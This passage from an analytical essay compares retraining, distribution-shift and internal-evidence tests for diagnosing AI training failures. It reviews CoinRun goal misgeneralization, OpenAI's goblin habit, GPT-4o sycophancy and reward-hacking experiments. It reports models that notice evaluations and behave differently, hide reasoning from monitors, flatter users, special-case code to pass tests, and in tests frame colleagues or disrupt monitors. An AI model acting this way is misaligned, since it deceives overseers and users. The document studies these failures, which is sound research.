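Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of randomized training levels. Randomizing 2 percent had already helped a lot, and larger shares improved the agents further. They counted agents that died or got stuck separately, to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a wrong goal. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, a little variety helped less. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Presumably this is because heading for the corner still works well when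 the cheese is somewhere near it, whereas running to the end of a level doesn't help an agent find a coin in the middle.

None of this shows why an agent learned to run right. If the designers of a second CoinRun agent had mistakenly given it 10 points for reaching the end of the level instead of for the coin, it would have received the same rewards as the real agent on the original training levels. With the same random seed, training would have produced an identical policy, which would miss the moved coins just as often. No shift test could therefore distinguish the agent with the flawed reward from the one with the correct reward.

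Armstrong and colleagues used this ambiguity. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared the training levels with unrewarded exploration of 50 test levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person had to choose the coin reward because the training levels didn't show which reward was right. Further training on that reward cut the miss rate from 41 to 28 percent.

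A shift test can also distinguish only goals that would lead to different behaviour in the new situations. Moving the coin counts against "get the coin", but "move right" and "go to the end wall" both remain possible. To distinguish these two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through, so "move right" fits its behaviour better. An agent may also have more than one goal. The shield collectors in the monster world still picked up apples, though fewer than agents trained on long episodes did.

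Sometimes it is unclear how the reward applies to a new situation. Ngo worried about this for very large shifts, but it can happen even in a small maze. A reward for reaching a yellow line does not determine whether a yellow gem or a red line should earn the points, so an agent that picks the gem has failed only if its designers cared about shape. After other shifts, the reward still clearly applies. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, despite receiving negative rewards that it could observe.

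### When the model recognizes the test

A shift test also assumes that the policy acts the same way in the test as in real use, which may not hold for language models. If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, the engineer measures only how it behaves when it suspects one.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to a news report on the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company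 Anthropic, considered whether it was in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

A model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring whether the model acted on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

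A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse as a result. If it behaves better, it can pass with a bad goal intact. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had affected them. A model may also behave worse if it decides that nobody real can get hurt, as Mythos 5 often did in the runs examined in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). So an engineer who knows only that a model suspected a test can't tell whether to adjust the result up or down.

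### Looking inside the system

Ngo's essay defines a goal as a representation, inside a policy's network, of some feature of outcomes. The representation must be strongly correlated with the policy's estimates of how good those outcomes are. A goal is final (it matters for its own sake) if this correlation stays strong after controlling for other features, and instrumental (it matters mainly as a means to something else) if the correlation becomes much weaker.

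CoinRun agents are convenient for this because one part of the network, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come. The other part, the actor, chooses actions, and training steers it towards those that lead to high predictions. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic had evidently learned to value the end of the level.

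The actor had learned a different goal from the critic. In the levels with the passable wall, the critic's value peaked just before the agent went through the wall. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but this one always kept going. The actor and critic were built on a shared network and trained on the same levels with the same reward, but they learned different substitutes for the coin. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

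Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image most influenced the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall and occasionally the coin, so on their own they could not rule out that the coin had some effect. Comparing images with and without the coin was more informative because it measured the coin's effect directly.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the coin in the actor of a CoinRun agent. They let the agent hand control to an expert agent that could deal with moved coins, and they trained two helper programs to decide when to do so. One helper received the game image, while the other received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer.

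| What the helper saw | Called the expert when the coin was present | Called the expert when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the game | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that saw the image reacted to the coin, while the one that saw the activations tended to call for help near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, since a helper can fail to use information that the activations contain. But if they are right, the agent could not have pursued the coin, because its training never required it to tell a coin from the background.

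A critic's prediction can also depend on something that the agent does not seek for its own sake. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent in the survival game Crafter by changing one feature of a scene at a time and recording the critic's prediction. The agent's inventory strongly affected the prediction, apparently because it indicates how far the episode has progressed. This alone does not show that the agent's goal is to fill its inventory.

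Finding a feature inside a network therefore doesn't show that it drives the behaviour. A stronger test is to alter the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. If an engineer erased a CoinRun agent's representation of the end wall and the agent still ran right as before, the representation did not matter for its movements. She could also try her method first on a model in which researchers had planted a known goal. But such methods have a mixed record outside the laboratory. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic environments remain largely unknown.

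Written reasoning is much easier to examine, but it may omit or misstate what led to an action. In the AISI tests that 凤凰网科技 describes, models had to solve maths problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems of about 6 minutes. A model that can do this might also be able to plan without writing the plan down, though the maths results don't show that it does. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored, so monitoring can reduce the evidence available. The reasons a model does give may also be bad ones,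 like the invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found.

Even perfect internal evidence would describe only the system as it is now. The CoinRun agent and its imaginary twin, which was rewarded for reaching the end of the level, would have the same parameters and therefore the same internal representations. Someone would have to look at the reward itself to find out which agent had the flawed one.

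### The expected verdicts

The table below gives the result each test should produce for five kinds of failure if none of the errors above occurs. It assumes that the retraining starts from the original model, that the corrected reward removes the advantage of the misbehaviour without penalizing it, and that a habit the model brought to training or kept from an earlier stage carries over to new situations.

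| Cause of the failure | Retraining test | Shift test | Internal-evidence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Failure disappears: reward | Misbehaviour stops where it would earn nothing: reward | Model tracks whatever the flawed reward pays for: reward |
| Disposition only | Failure remains: disposition | Misbehaviour continues without reward: learned goal | Unintended goal present: learned goal |
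| Both needed | Failure disappears: reward | Misbehaviour continues without reward: learned goal | Unintended goal present: learned goal |
| Either enough | Failure remains: disposition | Misbehaviour continues without reward: learned goal | Unintended goal present: learned goal |
| Chain | Failure disappears: reward | Misbehaviour continues without reward: learned goal | Unintended goal present: learned goal |

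The tests conflict when the failure requires both causes and when one cause leads to the other. In both cases, retraining points to the reward, while the other two tests point to the learned goal. Each result is correct but incomplete, because the reward was necessary for the failure and the finished policy does have the bad habit. If the habit didn't carry over to the new situations, the shift test would also point to the reward, and the engineer could easily miss the prior disposition's role.

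Since these two rows are identical, the three tests can't distinguish them. An engineer could separate them by keeping the flawed reward and training a different starting model, one without the suspected disposition. If both causes were needed, the failure should largely disappear. In a chain, the flawed reward would create the habit again. The shortcut of retraining the failed policy also does the most harm in a chain. The habit would persist under the new reward, so all three tests would point to the model, and the engineer would see no conflict that might prompt a closer look.

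When a failure is overdetermined, the tests do not conflict. Its row in the table is the same as the row for a bad disposition alone, so the tests agree on a diagnosis that leaves out the reward. As with the flattering chatbot, any repair made alone looks useless, so an engineer who trusted the three tests would replace the starting model and see almost no improvement.

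## How did reward and generalization combine in deployed models?

OpenAI has explained two failures of its chatbot ChatGPT in enough detail for outsiders to try the three tests on them. One was a mostly harmless habit of mentioning goblins, and the other was a burst of flattery that the company reversed within days. OpenAI did not publish a full set of tests for either, so some of the diagnosis below is inferred.

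### The goblin habit

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to check for those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52 percent. The increase did not especially alarm anyone at the time. The model was using the words in metaphors.

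ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This option's prompt told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so its mentions per response were about 78 times the rate in other responses. The prompt explains some of this difference because it asks for playful language.

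OpenAI then examined the training rewards with the help of Codex, its coding agent. It compared answers to the same tasks that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

This didn't explain the goblins in ordinary chats, because OpenAI had applied that reward only with the Nerdy prompt. So the company tracked the words during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To use made-up numbers, if mentions with the prompt rose from 1 in 100 answers to 5 in 100, mentions without it might have risen from 1 in 8,000 to 5 in 8,000. A habit can therefore spread beyond the prompt where it was rewarded and still be far more common with that prompt.

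OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. A model's own training answers, including some that mention goblins, can end up in the data for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. The next model then produces the words more readily. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This is the chain pattern, except that the habit can pass from one model to the next through the data.

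In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never offered with that personality, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had started before the investigators found the cause. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to talk about goblins. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures from training and filtered creature words out of the training data.

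### Applying the tests to the goblins

The reward audit points to the reward as a cause, but it is weaker evidence than a retraining test. It shows that the reward favoured answers with goblins in them, but not that the habit would have disappeared without the reward. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, which could explain their higher scores. OpenAI does not report testing this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the otherwise unchanged answer again.

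It is also debatable whether the reward was flawed in the Nerdy chats where it applied. Someone who chooses a nerdy, playful chatbot may be happy with the occasional goblin, and OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. If goblins were fine in Nerdy chats, the reward was roughly right there and the failure was that the habit spread. But the reward was flawed as well if even Nerdy users were getting too many. OpenAI says it had "unknowingly" given creature metaphors particularly high rewards, which suggests that the reward was flawed.

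The samples without the Nerdy prompt are close to a shift test, and they suggest generalization because the model used the words more even where the reward never applied. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

A badly chosen shift test would have missed the goblin habit. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested for the habit with direct questions, such as asking for a creature beginning with G or a topic for a chat about fantasy. GPT-5.5 did not mention goblins in any of 60 answers to three such questions. *Goblin Mode* took this as evidence against the idea that the habit came from training on human feedback. But the habit was to use goblins in metaphors, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. Ten tries per question is also very few. If goblins appeared in 1 of every 100 suitable answers, ten tries would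 miss them 90 percent of the time. Meanwhile, Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, had confirmed from its own traffic that OpenAI's models were using the words more.

The evidence from removing the Nerdy personality conflicts, since mentions fell in March but rose in GPT-5.5. It isn't safe to conclude from the fall that Nerdy caused the habit, or from the rise that the habit no longer depended on Nerdy. Retiring the personality changed the prompts the model received but not the model. If all the Nerdy responses had become ordinary ones, total mentions would have fallen by about 66 percent without any change to the policy.

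OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its training may still have included the Nerdy reward. The new rise in goblin mentions could have come from that reward, from goblins in the fine-tuning data, or from both. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have had to train one version with the reward and clean data, and another with the goblin data and no reward. Its eventual fix changed both at once, so even if the goblins disappeared completely, that would not show whether the reward, the data, or both had caused the rise.

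### What determines how far a habit spreads

OpenAI published no evidence from inside its models, but the case prompted experiments on smaller ones. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to imitate answers containing the word "goblin". The researchers trained each copy of a model on the same kind of examples under one of 15 system prompts, then tested it under the others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it stayed mostly confined to the prompt used in training.

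Zhao and colleagues repeated this with three other behaviours, including sycophancy and reward hacking. Before each training run, they measured how much the model's activations differed between the training prompt and its default prompt. The behaviour spread less when this difference was larger, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

How closely the behavior was tied to the training prompt also depended on the model's earlier training. In one set of runs, the goblin rate was 63.5 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under other prompts. The gap shrank to 4.8 points when the model had first learned from goblin examples without any system prompt. That sequence looks a lot like OpenAI's loop, in which goblins get into the general fine-tuning data and a later model goes through personality training.

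The researchers could also limit the habit's spread to other prompts. They added a penalty for changing the model's answers under its default prompt, while still training it on goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt. Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56 to 61 percent. The examples trained the same habit with and without the penalty, so something else must have determined how far it spread.

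Zhao and colleagues also tested the models' internals by replacing a trained model's activations at the system prompt with those of the untrained model. This greatly reduced goblin mentions in models whose habit had stayed local. The helpful-assistant model, whose habit had spread, responded more to replacing activations at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. That marker is the same whatever the system prompt, which would explain why a habit that depends on it appears across system prompts.

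These small models learned by imitation, not from a reward, so they can't establish what happened inside GPT-5.4. But they make it hard to argue that the Nerdy reward alone determined how widely the goblin references would spread.

### Was the reward the "root cause"?

OpenAI twice refers to the "root cause" of the goblins, evidently meaning the Nerdy reward. The best argument for the phrase is that the other causes lead back to that reward. The reward favoured the goblin words, mentions of goblins were concentrated where it applied, and they increased during training both there and elsewhere. If the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data came from earlier models trained with this reward, the data problem began with the reward too. OpenAI also reasonably argues that if its models had just picked up an internet fashion, it should have spread more evenly across personalities.

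The best argument against the phrase is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already produces, as Clay and colleagues found with the film quotation, and ChatGPT was using "gremlin" and "goblin" well before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first "gremlin" in the blogger's own chats to 23 November 2024, when ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" to 27 March 2025. Ace Linguist noticed the words mainly in casual conversations and suspects that they came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins. One person's chats can't establish how common the words were, but they do show that GPT-5.1 did not introduce them, and OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started earlier.

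The phrase also doesn't explain why the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, which is what most users would have complained about. It is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's remark that "many small incentives" shape a model's behaviour.

There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward drove the steep rise under the Nerdy prompt. Much of the rise elsewhere probably wouldn't have happened without it either, though no published retraining test confirms this. Calling the reward the "root cause" is fair if that means the earliest point at which OpenAI could easily have stopped the problem, but the prior disposition and the generalization also mattered.

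The essay *the goblins are the paperclips*, written the week after OpenAI's report, argues that people noticed the goblin habit only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. A change in how a model frames its answers would be much harder to find.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

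OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the main reason was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped tip the model towards sycophancy once they were combined.

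One change was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so this reward probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI also believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

When a model trains on a weighted combination of reward signals, a signal can lose influence without getting any worse if its weight falls. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below an honest one, while user feedback scores it 3 points above. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight and user feedback has 20 percent, the honest answer scores 1 point higher overall. If they have equal weight, the flattering answer scores half a point higher. An engineer who inspected only the primary signal would miss the problem, because its scores are the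 same in both cases.

OpenAI had evaluated the combined model before launch, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, those who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of OpenAI's deployment tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

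### A culprit and a combination

Later reporting complicates OpenAI's account. For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI made many candidate versions of the update and that one, known internally as HH, won the A/B test. According to the article, teams examined how HH was made after the complaints and traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

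That explanation is compatible with a combination of causes, even though it sounds like a return to a single one. If the teams found that HH became much less sycophantic without the extra weight on user feedback, they would have had good reason to blame that weight, even if the other changes had also been necessary to produce the sycophancy. The reporting does not say how they reached their conclusion.

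Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was itself sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The rollback therefore removed whatever HH had added but left a model that already tended to flatter. It shows that something in the update made the sycophancy worse, but it doesn't identify which change did so or provide a comparison with a model that didn't flatter.

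*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critique of OpenAI's explanation, points out that several changes made at once can interact unexpectedly, and that a new reward signal can undo an earlier fix. It also concludes that outsiders know much more about the bad decision to launch than about how the sycophancy arose.

### Why testing one change at a time is not enough

OpenAI says it often tests many minor adjustments independently and then combines them into one model. A made-up example using the log-odds from earlier shows the problem with this. Suppose the primary reward keeps the log-odds of a sycophantic answer at −5, and each of three changes raises them by 1.5.

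| Changes included | Log-odds | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0.7% |
| Any one | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| Any two | −2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.5 | 38% |

Tested alone, each change adds about 2 percentage points, which a team might well accept in return for better answers elsewhere. Adding the three separate effects to the baseline gives a forecast of about 7 percent for the combined model, but the actual figure is 38 percent. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines the interaction of three factors as this kind of difference, the actual result minus the sum of the baseline and the separate effects. Here the interaction is about 30 points, and tests of single changes can't measure it, however many users take part.

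Removing one change at a time from the finished model has the opposite problem. Taking out any one of the three lowers the failure rate from 38 to 12 percent, so whichever one the engineers remove first appears to cause about two thirds of the failures. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes the same problem with the components of a coding system and notes that neither method can separate the effect of a single component from the effect of a combination.

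A factorial design addresses this problem by testing combinations of changes as well as individual ones. Three changes require eight versions of the model, and ten require 1,024, so engineers may test only a well-chosen fraction. The coding-system researchers tested eight of 16 combinations in their main comparison, which still let them separate each component's own effect from the effects of pairs. But a fraction of that size can't fully separate the effects of different pairs, which matters here because OpenAI suspected a combined effect.

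None of this proves that an interaction caused the GPT-4o failure. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so a change could "look beneficial individually" while making the model much more sycophantic. The thumbs-up reward alone might have caused most of the increase in sycophancy without anyone noticing. A factorial design with the same measurements would have missed this too. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would need to measure sycophancy in versions with each change alone and with the changes combined. It has not published such results.

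### Later evidence on the suspected causes

Later research has tested some of the suspected causes in other models. Shapira and colleagues note that before this research, most of the evidence linking human feedback to sycophancy was observational, and that it was often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction was responsible.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) first examined three datasets of human preferences, measuring how much more often people chose the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena votes and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries.

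Feedback might teach a model to flatter users in two different ways, which the averages hide. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, the margin rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. A reward learned from those votes would be flawed because it would favour agreement where the model should push back. In HH-RLHF, the margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid moral ones, so people mostly rewarded agreement when it was deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn to associate agreement with reward more broadly, which would be closer to a misgeneralized goal. Thumbs-up data from ChatGPT could contain both problems, but OpenAI has not released it.

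OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality was someone else's, while long impersonal analysis slightly lowered it. These results suggest that OpenAI may have played down memory's effect too quickly, although a profile written for an experiment differs from ChatGPT's memory feature.

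The researchers also trained a small Llama model using an AI judge's scores as the reward. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. But the study measured the effects of preference data, judges and user profiles separately, so it can't show how much worse the problem would get if a model trained on feedback that favored agreement then received a user's profile.

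## What do experiments show when reward and disposition are varied separately?

OpenAI had to work out afterwards which of several changes had affected ChatGPT. In an experiment, researchers can keep the reward fixed and change the model, or do the reverse. Some have made a model cheat more by training it only on honest answers. Others have improved models at maths using random rewards. Neither result would be possible if the reward alone determined what a model learns.

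### Learning to cheat from honest answers

In 2025, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tried to train a model to cheat without rewarding cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with some tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so to pass them all the model had to add a special case that returned the mistaken answer. The researchers counted this as cheating.

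The researchers first had the model write solutions under a system prompt that encouraged it to cheat. The prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. The model cheated 28 percent of the time. The researchers then drew ten solutions per problem to pick honest ones from, and used another language model as a judge to remove any remaining cheats. They found two or three more by hand. The dataset had only 146 solutions.

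The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o-mini on these honest solutions. One copy trained with the original prompt, which encouraged cheating, and it learned to cheat less. The other trained on the same solutions with that encouragement removed, a change the researchers call re-contextualization. On new problems of the same kind, this second copy cheated significantly more than the model had before training. It cheated almost as much as a copy trained only on cheating solutions, but that copy had trained with the encouraging prompt and may have learned to cheat mainly when encouraged to.

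The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. The model mentioned the tests in half of these traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and pointed out that one test was wrong in 20 percent. In one problem, the program had to return the largest of three numbers, but a test expected 10 when one of the numbers was 30. The model reasoned that it should return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then wrote an ordinary, correct program, so both the reasoning and the program went into the honest dataset.

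A hypothetical model shows how training on honest examples could increase cheating. Suppose the model dwells on the tests in its reasoning for 10 percent of its answers, and cheats in half of those and never otherwise, so its cheating rate is 5 percent. After training, it dwells on the tests in half its answers, as in the examples, but cheats in only 30 percent of those, so its cheating rate rises to 15 percent. If the model had instead started out dwelling on the tests in 90 percent of its answers and cheating in 80 percent of those, the same training outcome would lower its cheating rate from 72 percent to 15 percent. If training went on long enough to stop the model from ever acting on such reasoning, the cheating would presumably disappear.

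Results on other models are consistent with this. After training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions without the encouraging prompt, GPT-4o cheated more than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after the same training. But in every model, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

These results also count against a purely subliminal effect, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though their content doesn't express it. The researchers expected such an effect not to carry over to a different base model. It may still have contributed to the increase in GPT-4o-mini, which was the largest.

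Nobody has yet run the most informative follow-up, which is to train on the code alone, without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the reasoning could not be the main cause. Azarbal predicted that a related test, halving how often the reasoning mentions test cases, would shrink the effect by 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and 70 percent in the other models. The evidence so far comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why the frontier models of the time cheated.

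### Was the feedback really perfect?

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner call their labels perfect, which seems right for the finished programs. But training also reinforced the model's reasoning, and some of that reasoning was about getting around the tests. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is wrongly rewarded if the designers also want valid reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also treats checking only the final answer as a gap in the reward.

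On that view, the reward was flawed, but if only the programs count, the reward was correct and the model generalized badly from it. The deception scenario in Shah's quiz raised the same disagreement. The researchers concluded that developers may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes, which is compatible with both views.

The objection is fair, but it leaves unclear what an engineer should correct. Deciding which reasoning to penalize is much harder than checking whether a program contains a special case. A good programmer would notice that a test is wrong and mention it, so a reward that penalized every such remark would discourage useful behavior. And if any undesirable thought in a trace makes the reward flawed, hardly any reward for a reasoning model will count as correct.

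The experiment isn't a standard case of goal misgeneralization either, as the researchers note. In CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and running right looked the same. Here, the training and test problems came from the same distribution, and in both sets an honest program looked different from a cheating one. The only mismatch was that the model wrote the solutions under one prompt and later trained on them under another. The failure appears without any shift in the problems, so you don't need a shift test to reveal it.

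The researchers' experiment shows that a model can cheat in use even if none of the outputs that earned it reward in training contained similar cheats. An engineer who audited only a cheating model's rewarded programs could therefore find no cheats in them. The researchers still think that frontier models that cheat were probably rewarded for similar cheats in training, and this common assumption remains a sensible first guess.

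### Training with the loopholes open and closed

A retraining test measures the effect of a flawed reward more directly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) ran one at AISI in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating on tests, also starts behaving badly in unrelated situations.

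The researchers used four open-weight models: Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). To change the models' dispositions, they trained them on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described three ways to cheat on programming tests. One was to end the program with a signal of success before the tests could fail. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on programming problems where all three cheats worked. Control runs used the same training with the cheats blocked.

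Training on the documents taught the models about specific cheats, but before reinforcement learning they still cheated extremely rarely unless a prompt encouraged it. When asked general questions about reward hacking, they mentioned those cheats 25 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models.

With the loopholes open, both Olmo models learned to cheat in both of their runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did. The documents and loopholes were the same, so the difference came from the models. One possible cause is that OpenAI had already put GPT-OSS through its own later stages of training, whereas the Olmo models started from an earlier stage. In separate runs, the researchers described the cheats in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. All four models then learned to cheat under most of the settings tried, even without the documents. GPT-OSS may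 therefore not have cheated in the first runs only because it never found the loopholes.

The researchers then gave the models six tests of broader misalignment. Their judge counted only clear cases, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking, and not confused answers. These are the results for the four runs that learned to cheat after the documents alone:

| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
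|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages don't show how much the results vary between tests and between runs. In the first run, the colleague test alone accounts for about 84 percent of the total. The two 7B runs differed only in their random seed, but their results on that test were 26 points apart. The researchers also chose to test a checkpoint from just after cheating peaked in each run, so the figures don't describe the whole of training.

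Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned with the loopholes open than in the control runs, where they were closed, which is good evidence that the flawed reward contributed. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 7B, the most misaligned model in the table. It drifted slightly towards misalignment even with the loopholes closed, so something else must have caused that drift, and the remaining difference between open and closed loopholes was less clearly significant. An engineer who compared the finished model only with its starting point would have attributed the whole increase to the flawed reward.

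Training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B significantly more misaligned than their original versions. The two smaller models showed no significant increase. For Olmo 32B, there is therefore evidence that both the documents and the loopholes contributed to misalignment. GPT-OSS 120B became more misaligned even though it never learned to cheat from the documents.

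Another set of runs mistakenly combined the documents with the descriptive prompt. In these runs, GPT-OSS 120B did learn to cheat, but its misalignment was significantly lower. Cheating and broader misalignment can therefore occur separately, so an engineer can't infer one from the other.

In the main experiments, every run with open loopholes also included either the documents or descriptions in the prompt, so the experiments can't show how much the documents changed the loopholes' effect.

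As a side result, Golechha and colleagues found similar cheating rates in two Olmo 7B runs that differed only in the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the larger penalty, the model more often worked towards a genuine solution in its written reasoning and then cheated anyway. Someone who applied the internal-evidence test by reading that reasoning would have found much less sign of cheating in that model. They made only a couple of such comparisons and don't claim that the penalty always has this effect.

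### The same bad reward in different models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to a complete comparison in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini, one with safety training and one without, and trained copies of each with a grader that rewarded either accurate or inaccurate answers. The answers were computer code or advice on health, law and car maintenance.

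Rewarding inaccurate answers made both versions of the model broadly misaligned, and the version without safety training substantially more so. The two faults interacted, as they did in the earlier worked example.

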